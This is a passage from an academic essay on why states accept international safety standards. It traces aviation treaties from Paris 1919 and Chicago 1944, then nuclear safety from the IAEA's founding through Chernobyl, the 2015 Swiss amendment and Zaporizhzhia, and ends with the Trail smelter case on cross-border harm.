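The First World War settled the argument about airspace in favour of national control. A commission of the Paris Peace Conference drafted a convention in seven months, though it also spent much of its time on how to stop Germany from rebuilding an air force. According to ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention*, 27 of 38 states signed the convention on 13 October 1919. Article 1 recognised each state's complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory. Members also agreed to let one another's aircraft fly over their territory, except in restricted zones, and to accept one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences. Eight annexes set common rules on subjects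 such as aircraft lights, pilots' qualifications, maps and weather reports.

The treaty also penalised states for staying out. Under Article 5 of the *Convention Relating to International Air Navigation*, members could admit aircraft from non-member states only by "a special and temporary authorisation". The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members later applied the same principle.

In aviation, the penalty in Article 5 seems to have put states off. ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism* names Article 5 as one of two provisions that quickly became controversial, the other being the one that gave members unequal votes. The convention came into force on 11 July 1922, and its governing commission approved a change to Article 5 that October, according to the *Protocol relative to an Amendment to Article 5 of the Convention* (1925). Members did not get equal votes until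 1933.

A threat to exclude outsiders works only if they want access, and in the 1920s few wanted it. Airlines rarely flew beyond their own continent, so the United States lost little by staying out of a mainly European treaty. It also disliked the commission's formal link to the League of Nations, which it had declined to join. Russia and China were closed to international air traffic. For all three countries, the access gained by joining (*m* in the adoption condition) was close to zero.

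Thirty-seven states eventually ratified the Paris convention and four of them left, leaving 33 parties in 1940, out of about fifty sovereign states. Slotemaker's 1932 thesis on air law also covered two rival agreements, one Ibero-American and one Pan-American. The Pan-American convention, signed at Havana in 1928, provided for more commercial freedom but had no permanent office, and only eleven states ratified it. ICAO notes that several states outside the Paris convention, including Germany, Mexico and Brazil, applied most of its principles anyway. One would expect this of rules that mainly help pilots and controllers understand one another, since a state benefits from following them whether or not it joins.

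### Chicago, 1944: who came and what they wanted

The United States invited 53 governments to a conference in Chicago. It also invited the Danish and Thai ministers in Washington to attend in a personal capacity. The invitation, which ICAO reproduces, listed eight subjects on which earlier talks had found substantial agreement. Seven concerned matters such as transit, operating rights, fares, subsidies and airports. The eighth was the need for uniform operating and safety standards, together with standard navigation aids and communications. The invitation's first objective was to open air routes as the war receded. Its text uses the word "safety" once and never uses the word "accident".

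ICAO's records give different attendance figures for the conference. Its published list of delegates names 52 governments, including the host. ICAO also gives a figure of 54 nations, which evidently includes the Danish and Thai ministers, who had no vote. Only Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union declined to take part. The number of states that signed the convention on the last day is less certain. ICAO's *1944* gives both 36 and 40, while another ICAO history gives 52, which is probably the number that attended rather than the number that signed. The conference opened on 1 November and closed with the signing on 7 December, although one ICAO history puts the signing in November.

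The main dispute was over commercial rights, which negotiators divided into five "freedoms of the air". The table uses the definitions in a 1945 US State Department briefing paper and the position Britain restated to the department that July.

| Freedom | Right | British position |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fly over a country without landing | Accepted |
| Second | Land for fuel or repairs | Accepted |
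| Third | Carry traffic from the airline's home country | Hoped to include it in a convention |
| Fourth | Carry traffic back to the home country | Hoped to include it in a convention |
| Fifth | Carry traffic between two foreign countries on the route | Thought it needed different treatment |

The fifth freedom mattered most to airlines with long routes. The American Historical Association gives the example of an aircraft flying from New York to Calcutta, which would fly on with empty seats if it could not pick up new passengers where others got off. Such routes had needed heavy subsidies before the war.

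The Americans wanted the fifth freedom, with no limit on the number of flights. Britain and Canada wanted an international authority to regulate traffic, while Australia and New Zealand proposed international control of the services themselves. A British memorandum in the papers of Berle, the head of the American delegation, said that a country should have its own traffic interest in a route before operating on it.

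These positions fitted what each country stood to gain. The war had grounded nearly all European airlines, while American ones kept flying and even prospered. According to *McVey to Bruce* (McVey, 1944), a cable from Australia's head of civil aviation, Berle told Australian officials in June 1944 that only countries that had been overrun, or that had little aircraft industry, would favour international control. Berle added that the United States had become the largest producer of aircraft and wanted to keep as much of the industry as possible, partly for defence.

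*Hodgson to Evatt* (Hodgson, 1944), a cable from an Australian delegate to his minister, describes what this meant for a smaller country. If traffic justified five American flights a day to London, the United States wanted the right to send all five on to Australia, picking up passengers on the way. Australia's service to New Zealand would face open competition, and Australia would get nothing comparable in return.

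### Why the technical rules went separately

The talks reached an impasse on 20 November, and Roosevelt and Churchill took over by telegram. On 22 November, Churchill suggested that if the Americans could not confirm an earlier compromise, the conference should settle the common ground and postpone the rest (Churchill Archives Centre, 1944). Roosevelt replied two days later that failure to reach a satisfactory agreement could have serious repercussions, according to the Centre's summary of his telegram. Then Canada told its Commonwealth partners that, without a regulator, it would not grant even the first two freedoms.

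The technical work had gone much faster. Aviation News (1944), an American trade magazine, predicted on 13 November that technical rules would be the conference's first achievement. By 22 November, three weeks after the opening, all ten technical subcommittees had finished. The New Zealand delegation's report, published in the *Evening Post* as *Civil Aviation*, described substantial agreement among 51 nations on airworthiness, air traffic control, communications, navigation aids and the search for missing aircraft. The delegation gave the differing standards in the Paris and Havana conventions as a practical reason for wanting common rules. When Hodgson wrote on 28 November, the technical delegates had gone home.

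Governments had reasons to separate the two subjects besides their deadlock on one of them. Berle had told the Australians in June that any international authority would be limited to safety and operating standards, common navigation and weather facilities, and similar matters. The conference also kept the subjects apart from its first days. According to ICAO, one committee had separate subcommittees for air navigation and air transport, which worked from an American and a Canadian draft respectively. Hodgson writes that the United States and the Latin American countries refused to accept any authority with more than advisory and technical functions. The separation gave the Americans common technical rules without a regulator that could limit their airlines.

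The technical rules were also easier to accept. Airlines compete for the same passengers, but they all gain if controllers use the same signals. The commission set up under the 1919 convention had worked on such rules for two decades, and wartime flying had added experience. The conference also hired the commission's secretary general, Albert Roper, as a consultant. The texts were still drafts, so no government had yet committed to hiring inspectors or grounding aircraft. The quick agreement of 1944 is therefore weak evidence of the burdens governments would accept for safety.

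The conference ended with a convention, twelve draft technical annexes and several agreements on commercial rights. States could sign a transit agreement covering the first two freedoms or a transport agreement covering all five, and pairs of states could use a standard form to negotiate routes. Britain accepted only the first two freedoms and urged other governments to do the same. ICAO writes that both Roosevelt and Churchill considered the convention a failure because it did not settle routes and market shares. Their disappointment suggests that safety was not their main aim, since the conference had produced draft technical standards.

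### Article 33: from safety standard to entry ticket

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention linked the two subjects again. It requires members to recognise each other's certificates and licences where the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards", as quoted in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, South Africa's paper for ICAO's Assembly. The 1919 convention also provided for mutual recognition, but much of the world had not joined it.

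Before an airline can fly to another country, the two governments must agree on the route, which Article 33 does not require them to do. Even after they agree, the destination may refuse the airline's papers if the home state's requirements fall short of the standard, and the airline can then lose the use of the route. Meeting the standard therefore gives an airline access only where the governments have also agreed on the route.

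A common minimum standard also saves a great deal of negotiation. The 52 governments at Chicago formed 1,326 possible pairs, and without a shared standard, the two governments in each pair that wanted air services would have had to decide whether to trust each other's certificates. A shared standard gives each state a single set of requirements to meet, and the benefit of meeting them grows as more states join.

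Article 33 also limits the states that receive foreign aircraft. A government with a large market cannot reject a foreign certificate just because its own rules are stricter, so a smaller country that meets the minimum has some protection against safety rules designed to keep out its airlines. A government concerned mainly about dangerous foreign aircraft would probably have wanted to keep full power to refuse them. By accepting the article, each government gave up some of its power to protect itself in return for the same concession from others.

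The wording is weak because recognition depends on the requirements under which a state issues its certificates, and a state can have excellent requirements but hardly any inspectors. The article also names nobody to judge whether a state meets the minimum. ICAO's audits and the ratings that some governments give foreign regulators came decades later.

### The Soviet Union joins late

The Soviet Union would have gained little from joining the international aviation system in 1944. Moscow recalled its delegation on the way to the Chicago conference, officially because Spain, Switzerland and Portugal, which it accused of hostility, would be there. Takada's *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* treats this sudden cancellation as one of the conference's two serious problems, alongside the dispute between Britain and the United States. American officials were less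 worried. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Post-War Aviation* (1944), they pointed out that Russia was off the main air routes and could not gain much, and that it might lose by letting foreign aircraft cross its territory.

Moscow does not seem to have objected to common technical rules. According to the newspaper report *American Victory*, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull said after talks with the Soviet government in June and July 1944 that both sides favoured an international authority with technical and consultative functions. The conference created something close to this. The delegates left a seat on the interim council empty for the Soviet Union, which did not join for another 26 years.

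Harris's *Aeroflot and Pan Am* describes how Aeroflot, the only Soviet airline, competed with the American carrier Pan Am from the 1950s for routes and influence in newly independent countries. In 1968 the two airlines became partners in a direct service between New York and Moscow. *The World's Largest Airline*, also by Harris, draws on this partnership to argue that Aeroflot took on some habits of a capitalist corporation. The Soviet Union deposited its instrument of adherence to the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* on 15 October 1970, and its adherence took effect on 14 November.

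The timing fits the idea that states join when they have routes to protect, but it does not prove it. Aeroflot was already flying to New York before the Soviet Union joined, so a bilateral agreement had been enough to gain access. Membership may have made that access more secure or easier to extend to other countries. Joining may also have been part of the wider improvement in relations with the West, of which Harris sees the New York route as an early sign. The Soviet instrument contains no statement of motive, only two objections, one to the convention's outdated language about colonial territories and the other to the rules that prevented some states from joining.

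New routes brought more foreign aircraft into Soviet airspace, so fear of those aircraft could in principle also explain the change. But the Soviet Union had dealt with that danger for decades by keeping foreign aircraft out and could have continued to do so, whereas it could not get its own aircraft into other countries on its own.

### Taiwan is left out

Taiwan has the opposite problem. Its airlines fly abroad and foreign airlines cross the airspace it manages, yet it has no seat at ICAO. The Chinese delegation at Chicago represented the Republic of China, whose government moved to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war. In 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and ICAO did the same within weeks. Taiwanese officials attended ICAO's Assembly as guests in 2013, but ICAO did not invite them to the next one, in 2016.

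Leaving Taiwan out of the International Civil Aviation Organization makes it harder to share safety information with the people who control a busy piece of airspace, and it makes no passenger safer. Most governments have accepted this because they do not want to treat Taiwan as a state, or do not want to quarrel with Beijing over it. They have put the question of sovereignty ahead of the shared interest in safety, which suggests that they do not value membership chiefly as protection against one another's accidents.

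Taiwan's regulator follows ICAO's standards even though Taiwan is not a member and has no vote on them. One reason is surely that it wants safe aviation at home. Another is that Taiwan's airlines need permission to land in other countries, and those countries can insist on the standards. The need for access to foreign airports can therefore give a government a reason to comply even when it cannot join ICAO.

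### How much of the record concerns harm

Negotiators worried about dangers from the air, but mostly about military ones. In 1910 the French worried about German officers, and in 1919 the victors worried about German rearmament. The Chicago Convention's preamble, reproduced in IFATCA's *The Chicago Convention*, says that the "abuse" of civil aviation "can become a threat to the general security". At Chicago, the head of the New Zealand delegation warned of ill feeling between nations if airlines competed ruthlessly. Berle opened by saying that there could be no question of giving up or qualifying sovereignty, according to the newspaper report *The Air Conference*.

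The technical work covered accidents, and ICAO's contents list for the conference proceedings shows one subcommittee on airworthiness and another on accident investigation. But when Berle and the New Zealanders explained why they wanted common standards, they talked about uniform operation and conflicting rules, not about protecting their citizens from badly maintained foreign aircraft. The idea that aviation "could only be as safe as its weakest link" appears in a recent account of ICAO's history in UN Today. That is a reasonable description of ICAO's work now, but the invitation and the delegates' cables of 1944 contain nothing like it.

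On this evidence, the negotiations were mainly about access and sovereignty, then about compatible rules, with harm from foreign accidents a minor theme. This ranking probably understates concern for safety a little. Delegates cabled their ministers when they needed instructions, and they needed them on the fifth freedom rather than on technical matters such as altimeters. An aim that every government shared would have caused few arguments and so left little trace in the record.

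The reasons governments gave also can't be taken at face value. American delegates spoke of freedom when their country had the most aircraft, while the British, who needed time to catch up, spoke of order. The Soviet complaint about Spain, Switzerland and Portugal may have been sincere or a convenient way to avoid discussing who could fly over Soviet territory. A government's willingness to accept a loss is harder to fake. Canada was prepared to withhold even the right to fly over its territory, and Britain was prepared to leave Chicago without a commercial agreement. The delegates' cables and reports contain no comparable threat over a safety rule.

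## The negotiating record of nuclear safety

In 1944, a government could want common aviation safety rules because they would help its airlines win foreign routes. Governments negotiating over reactor safety had no such incentive, so if fear of foreign accidents alone can make states accept a standard, the record of those negotiations should contain evidence of it.

### What governments founded the IAEA to do

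President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Its Statute was approved by governments in October 1956 and came into force in July 1957. Article II of the original text, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1958), says the agency should "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and should ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Article III lists the agency's functions, which include setting safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to life and property.

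Reactor accidents can hardly have been the founders' main worry, because only a handful of power reactors existed in 1956. The fire at Windscale in England, the first reactor accident to spread fallout over other countries, came three months after the Statute took effect. The fallout that people feared in the 1950s came from weapons tests. In 1955, after many such tests, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee to measure radiation levels and assess their effects. So when governments wrote the Statute, they knew that radioactivity crossed borders, but they still gave the agency no authority over how a country built or ran its reactors.

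### Why safety stayed national

For the next three decades, nuclear safety regulation was almost exclusively the work of sovereign states, as Barkenbus (1987) observed in *Nuclear power safety and the role of international organization*. Half a dozen countries supplied nuclear technology to all the others and did most of the research and rule-making, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Those countries had their own regulators and rules that fitted their own designs, so an international standard offered them little.

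The IAEA's members also disagreed over funding. Some countries without nuclear power feared that a larger safety programme would take money from the technical help they received, which could be their main reason for belonging to the agency, while the nuclear weapons states feared losing money for safeguards.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radioactivity and did no measurable harm in other countries, but it frightened the public and helped reduce orders for new plants. The IAEA responded with voluntary services. It offered teams of experienced managers to visit a plant at a government's invitation and write a confidential report, and in 1983 it began a system for sharing incident reports. The United States did not take part until August 1986, and then only through a separate Western agency.

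The IAEA had also begun writing a full set of safety standards for nuclear plants in 1975 and had 60 documents by 1986. In 1983 it surveyed 62 member states that had or planned nuclear power. GAO reports that only nine said they had endorsed the standards or made them a regulatory requirement. Three of the nine (Portugal, Thailand and Turkey) had no working nuclear plant. The other six had 19 of the world's 396 power reactors in early 1987, or about 5%.

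Some officials wanted more. The agency's Director General raised the idea of universal safety standards in 1982, and Rosen, the head of its safety division, argued in *Establishment of an international nuclear safety body* for a panel of experts that would write common principles without encroaching on national regulators. Rosen mentioned that safety problems cross borders, but he also made arguments about trade and reputation, complaining that differing national rules burdened the international nuclear market and might have reduced public confidence.

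Most governments did not want a binding agreement even on emergencies. Between 1981 and 1984, the United States tried to persuade others to negotiate a convention on helping one another after a nuclear accident, but many thought it would intrude on national matters and preferred the non-binding guidelines that the IAEA published in 1984.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could supply power until the backup diesel generators started. They had withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off some safety systems. Power surged, explosions destroyed the reactor and part of its building, and the burning graphite core carried radioactive material high into the air.

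The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, went off as a worker walked past. The staff first suspected a leak from their own reactor. Swedish officials then questioned Moscow, which announced the accident that evening. Official notice also took two days to reach the IAEA. About four days after the explosion, Soviet citizens on the agency's staff unofficially asked American colleagues where to buy a plastic film that would hold radioactive dust to the ground, and the Americans named a company.

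The harm abroad was large enough to measure. Scientists often treat land as contaminated if it has more than 37,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137 per square metre. More than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe exceeded that level, about 70% of it in what are now Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Sweden had about 12,000 square kilometres of contaminated land, Finland 11,500 and Austria 8,600, a tenth of its territory.

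Governments far from Chernobyl had to restrict food. The European Community briefly suspended imports of fresh food from much of Eastern Europe, then limited radioactive caesium to 370 becquerels per kilogram in milk and baby food and 600 in other food. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on almost 9,800 farms, and lifted the last of these controls only in 2012. Norway allowed ten times as much caesium in reindeer meat as in most other food, because a stricter limit would have ruined the Sami herders who made their living from it.

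In 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on measures for responding to nuclear accidents rather than on common safety standards. If exposure to foreign accidents leads states to accept such standards, they should have been most willing to do so then, when governments had proof of the danger and their voters were frightened and angry. Cameron (2009) argues in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* that all governments with nuclear plants, and those likely to suffer from an accident, had come to see a common interest in international safety measures.

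### Two conventions in five months

In May 1986 the IAEA's Board called for experts to draft two conventions urgently. About 160 experts from 56 countries met from 21 July until mid-August, and the agency's General Conference adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must promptly tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply the information they need to limit the harm, and respond promptly if they ask for more.

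The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets terms on which states can help one another. Members tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could offer. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, but it doesn't have to send anything. The requesting state directs the work on its territory, provides what local facilities it can, and normally protects foreign helpers from prosecution and lawsuits.

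France and Italy immediately noticed a weakness in the duty to notify. The country with the accident judges whether the release is significant for others, so a government that wanted to delay could claim that it was not. GAO reports that the United States and other countries deliberately left "significant" undefined. They argued that a numerical threshold would require instant calculations when data were poor, and could discourage prompt reporting. The convention also excludes nuclear weapons accidents because the five nuclear weapons states did not want to disclose military secrets, although all five promised to report such accidents voluntarily.

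Chernobyl changed what governments would sign. Many had refused an emergency convention only two years earlier, but by March 1987 more than 60 states had signed each of the two new ones. Both drew on guidelines that the IAEA had already published, which partly explains the speed. Neither required anyone to change a reactor, so the cost (*c*) in the adoption condition was close to zero. Early warning still helps a neighbouring state, which can keep cattle indoors and hand out iodine tablets before the radioactive cloud arrives.

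### The first call for binding standards

Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted to prevent accidents as well. They proposed mandatory safety standards with international inspections to verify compliance, and Austria and West Germany suggested safeguards as one possible model. Austria had built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf but never started it, after voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum. It had no working reactors of its own to upgrade but was exposed to its neighbours' reactors. Finland had four reactors and West Germany 21, so both had something to lose from mandatory standards, though probably less than countries with weaker rules.

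The United States led the resistance to binding safety standards and international inspections. Reagan and the leaders of other industrial nations had declared in May 1986 that each country bore full responsibility for the safety of its own plants. The American ambassador to the IAEA called safety standards and inspections "jealously guarded national prerogatives". American officials also argued that a binding standard would be only as strict as the least demanding countries would accept, and that inspections would need experts in every type of reactor. The State Department expected safety inspections to cost more than safeguards, which already cost $38 million a year.

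In November 1986 the IAEA brought together more than 170 experts from 48 countries, who concluded that mandatory rules were unnecessary. The agency's members instead added $2.3 million to its $16.9 million nuclear energy and safety budget for 1987. GAO found that members believed almost unanimously that compulsory standards and inspections would infringe on sovereignty. Barkenbus thought the IAEA was unlikely to become a powerful "watchdog", but that small changes might in time give it a significant role. The record since then has largely supported him.

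### How a safety treaty became an incentive convention

The collapse of communism reopened the question. Western engineers could now inspect Soviet-designed reactors, and many of the older ones lacked emergency cooling systems, structures to contain a release, or properly trained staff. Several of the countries that ran them had no effective regulator. From May 1992, representatives of nearly half of the IAEA's 114 members met in Vienna to draft a nuclear safety convention.

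GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) is unusually good evidence of what these governments wanted, because GAO interviewed representatives of 24 of them during the talks. Twenty-one favoured general principles and opposed international enforcement. The other three, which ran no nuclear plants but had neighbours that did, wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator.

The auditors did not name the three, but they listed the 24 countries and noted that all but one of the 21 had plants operating or under construction. Only Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal on the list had neither, so the three must be among those four. Finland and Germany, which had called for mandatory standards in 1986, therefore now preferred general principles. They may have decided that Russia and its neighbours would sign only a weaker treaty.

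The United States argued for an incentive convention. Its officials told the auditors that countries with dangerous reactors would probably refuse a strict treaty they could not obey, and that a treaty without those countries would be useless. The United States also opposed using the IAEA's standards even as a benchmark in the reviews, saying that experience mattered more. Two of the three countries that wanted binding rules rejected the claim that such rules would lower safety. They said that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards and that the purpose was to bring the worst reactors up to a minimum.

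Each side had a point. Barrett's work on participation suggests that a strict treaty might have kept out the countries that most needed to improve. But the weaker treaty could attract those countries because it required so little of them. The deputy director of the IAEA's own safety division said the draft would be technically flawed unless it dealt with the reactors people were worried about.

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. Its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), acknowledges the potential for "transboundary impacts" and describes the treaty as a commitment to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards". Members must have a safety law and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. They must review the safety of existing plants and make all reasonably practicable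 improvements. If a plant cannot reach the required level, its government should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider energy supply and economic effects in choosing the date. Members must also consult neighbours that a proposed plant is likely to affect.

The convention's members review one another's national reports every three years. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, listed 95 ratifications on a page it stopped updating in April 2026. In 2015, when the convention had 77 parties, every country with nuclear plants except Iran already belonged. Nearly all later members must therefore have had no plant to upgrade when they joined, so the growth in membership is weak evidence about states' willingness to bear costs.

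### What closed the most dangerous reactors

Western governments paid for new equipment, training and regulators to protect themselves from Soviet-designed reactors, rather than relying on the convention. Some of the money went through a fund that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development set up in 1993. Ukraine agreed in 1995 to close the rest of the Chernobyl plant in return for Western help, and the last reactor there stopped in December 2000. The steel shelter later built over the destroyed reactor cost about €1.5 billion, and more than 40 countries contributed. These payments fit the simple model in which an exposed neighbour pays the state that would otherwise not act.

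The European Union could also withhold membership. It required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close eight Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining, and it helped pay for the closures. All eight shut between 2002 and 2009, including two in Lithuania of the same type as Chernobyl's. Existing members made the demand because they feared accidents, but the candidates had run these reactors for years despite the danger to their own people, and they agreed to close them in return for membership and money.

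Austria used the same leverage against the Czech plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border. In 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings, and politicians threatened to obstruct the Czech Republic's entry to the Union. In December the two governments agreed on further safety checks and a direct line for exchanging information, but the plant stayed open. Austria had been exposed to the risk from Czech reactors throughout the 1990s, and it got these concessions when the Czech Republic needed its vote to join the Union.

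### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and forced about 160,000 people from their homes. In its 2010 report to the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Japan had said it was implementing the treaty. According to *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015), it had fallen short on the independence of its regulator and the siting of its plants. Other members had urged Japan in 2008 to review how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes, but they had no power to make it act.

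Russia and Switzerland responded to the accident by proposing compulsory IAEA standards and peer reviews. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment to the convention's article on reactor design. The text, given in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required countries to design plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". More importantly, it would have applied these aims to existing plants to help identify and make safety improvements.

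The rule would have cost little for new reactors, since recent designs mostly met it, but old reactors were a problem. Europeans had long required plant owners to keep upgrading, whereas American regulators preferred cheaper measures that they considered effective. France's main operator was spending about €10 billion ($13 billion at the time) on extra protection for 59 reactors, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. American companies expected to spend about $3 billion on roughly 100 reactors, or about $30 million each, compared with $220 million each in France. Work on the French scale would have cost American plants about $19 billion more, when cheap natural gas was already threatening to put some of them out of business.

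The United States and Russia worked together against the amendment, even though the conflict in Ukraine had brought their relations to their worst point since the Cold War. American officials also feared that an amendment based on European practice would make it look as if the United States took safety less seriously. Reactor manufacturers lobbied their governments too, because the precise requirements could have favoured one design over another. The French design and a Russian one catch a molten core in a structure outside the reactor vessel, while an American design aims to keep it inside.

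Opponents also gave less self-interested reasons. They told Reuters that ratification by national parliaments would take years (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*), and some diplomats thought a harsher treaty would deter countries already reluctant to accept reviews. The concern about delay was reasonable, because an amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties, and a 2005 amendment to another nuclear treaty had still not taken effect. But governments could still have made a non-binding promise while a binding amendment awaited ratification.

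The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and dropped the amendment within a day. It unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has similar aims but no legal force. The declaration calls for regular assessments of existing plants and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who presided, warned against a "two tiered, two speed" regime. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2015), the Russian delegate welcomed that the convention had survived intact and its members had not split.

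ENSI, the Swiss regulator, presented the result as a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. Its director, Hans Wanner, said that forcing a vote would have been counterproductive because the opponents could have refused to ratify. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's English version of the remark, he says only that the goal would not have been achieved without the major nuclear powers, which fits his other remarks better. France's regulator regarded the outcome as a setback.

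### Exposure and cost

According to ENSI, the amendment's supporters were countries without nuclear plants and countries such as Switzerland and France whose own laws already required the improvements. Neither group would have had to spend much more. The table compares positions over three decades.

| State | Likely cost of a binding rule | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | None, as it had no working reactor | Asked for mandatory standards in 1986 |
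| France | Low by 2015, as refits were under way | Preferred general principles in 1993; backed the Swiss amendment |
| United States | High, with about 100 mostly old reactors | Opposed binding standards in 1986, 1993 and 2015 |
| Russia | High for its old reactors | Proposed compulsory reviews in 2011; opposed the amendment |
| China | Low for its many new reactors | Rejected compulsory reviews in 2011; gave the amendment some support in 2014 |

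France is the most informative case because its exposure to foreign accidents changed little between 1993 and 2015, while the extra cost of a binding rule fell once French and European law required the work anyway. China's record fits the adoption condition less neatly, because compulsory reviews would have cost it little money. China objected to outside authority over its plants, and the condition covers that objection only if *c* includes the loss of national control as well as construction and equipment costs.

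Exposure to cross-border harm influenced which countries spoke up. Austria, downwind of several countries' reactors, campaigned for strict rules for decades. But it could offer countries with old plants no benefit to match the cost of rebuilding them, except when those countries wanted to join the European Union.

### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and it lies on the front line. All six reactors are in cold shutdown and produce no electricity, but the plant still needs outside power to cool the fuel in the reactors and the spent fuel in its storage pools. If that supply fails, the plant depends on diesel generators.

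That supply has become much less reliable. The IAEA's *Update 333* records the plant's twelfth loss of all outside power, on 13 December 2025. The 28th came on 25 November 2026, reportedly because of military activity (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). More than half of the losses have therefore happened in the past year. By November the plant had only one working external line, and staff shut off the site's heating to save diesel.

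A large radioactive release from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant would endanger both Russia and Ukraine, and each accuses the other of putting the plant at risk, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). They have cooperated only for limited periods. Since October 2025, the IAEA has negotiated local truces so that crews can repair power lines. The ninth took effect on 5 December 2026, and Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that crews completed the repairs needed to restore the plant's outside power supply. A few days earlier, the plant had received 100 tonnes of diesel, reportedly its first delivery since March.

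The truces show that shared danger can make even enemies cooperate when the threat is close and the remedy requires only small concessions. The plant had fuel for little more than ten days under its emergency arrangements, so both sides could see roughly what would happen if nobody repaired the line. This resembles the laboratory game with a known threshold, in which most groups did enough to escape disaster. Neither government has accepted a lasting ban on military activity around the plant, which would be a much larger concession. Other sites are also at risk. In February 2025 a drone pierced the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl (IAEA, *Update 276*, 2025).

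War is an extreme case, and negotiators did not design the Convention on Nuclear Safety for it. But the two armies cut the plant's power 28 times despite their mutual exposure, so such exposure is not enough to make states put reactor safety first.

### The operators' own reason to cooperate

Companies that run nuclear reactors have a more direct stake in one another's safety than most governments have, because the industry shares a reputation. Italy had three working reactors when Chernobyl exploded. Its voters turned against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and the country closed its last plants in 1990. An operator's own safety measures therefore cannot remove the business risk posed by a badly run plant on another continent.

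Within months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and rates them. The ratings can affect what a company pays for insurance. After Chernobyl, operators from many countries set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They launched it in Moscow in May 1989, years before governments agreed on a safety treaty, and Soviet plants took part from the start. Teams of engineers from member companies visit one another's plants and report their findings confidentially.

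WANO avoided the dispute over sovereignty because its members are companies, so a visit from foreign engineers gives no foreign government any authority. A careful operator cannot exclude a careless one from the industry, so its best option is to help that operator improve. Sending a few engineers costs far less than losing its own plant in a referendum after an accident elsewhere.

The same concern for reputation explains why the reports are confidential, and it gives operators a reason to hide problems from the public. Tokyo Electric Power, a WANO member that owned Fukushima Daiichi, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years. In 2008, other governments criticised Japan for being slow to reform the reporting system that had let false inspection data through, according to documents that Bloomberg obtained. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi led to the shutdown of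 every reactor in Japan, including those owned by other companies.

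## What the law on cross-border harm has required

A government that had to pay for the damage its accidents did abroad would have a reason to prevent them even if it cared only about its own people. In the two-state model, the standard cost the state 10 and saved it 6 at home and its neighbour another 6. If the state expected to compensate its neighbour in full, the standard would be worth 12 to it and it would adopt the standard. If it thought the chance of having to pay was less than two-thirds, it would still refuse. Liability therefore gives states a reason to accept standards only if they think they will probably have to pay.

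### The duty to prevent harm

The modern rule began with a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to let three arbitrators settle the dispute, as the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) records. Canada had already agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. It also imposed operating controls on the smelter and provided for compensation if damage recurred, according to *Judicial Decisions Involving Questions of International Law* (1941).

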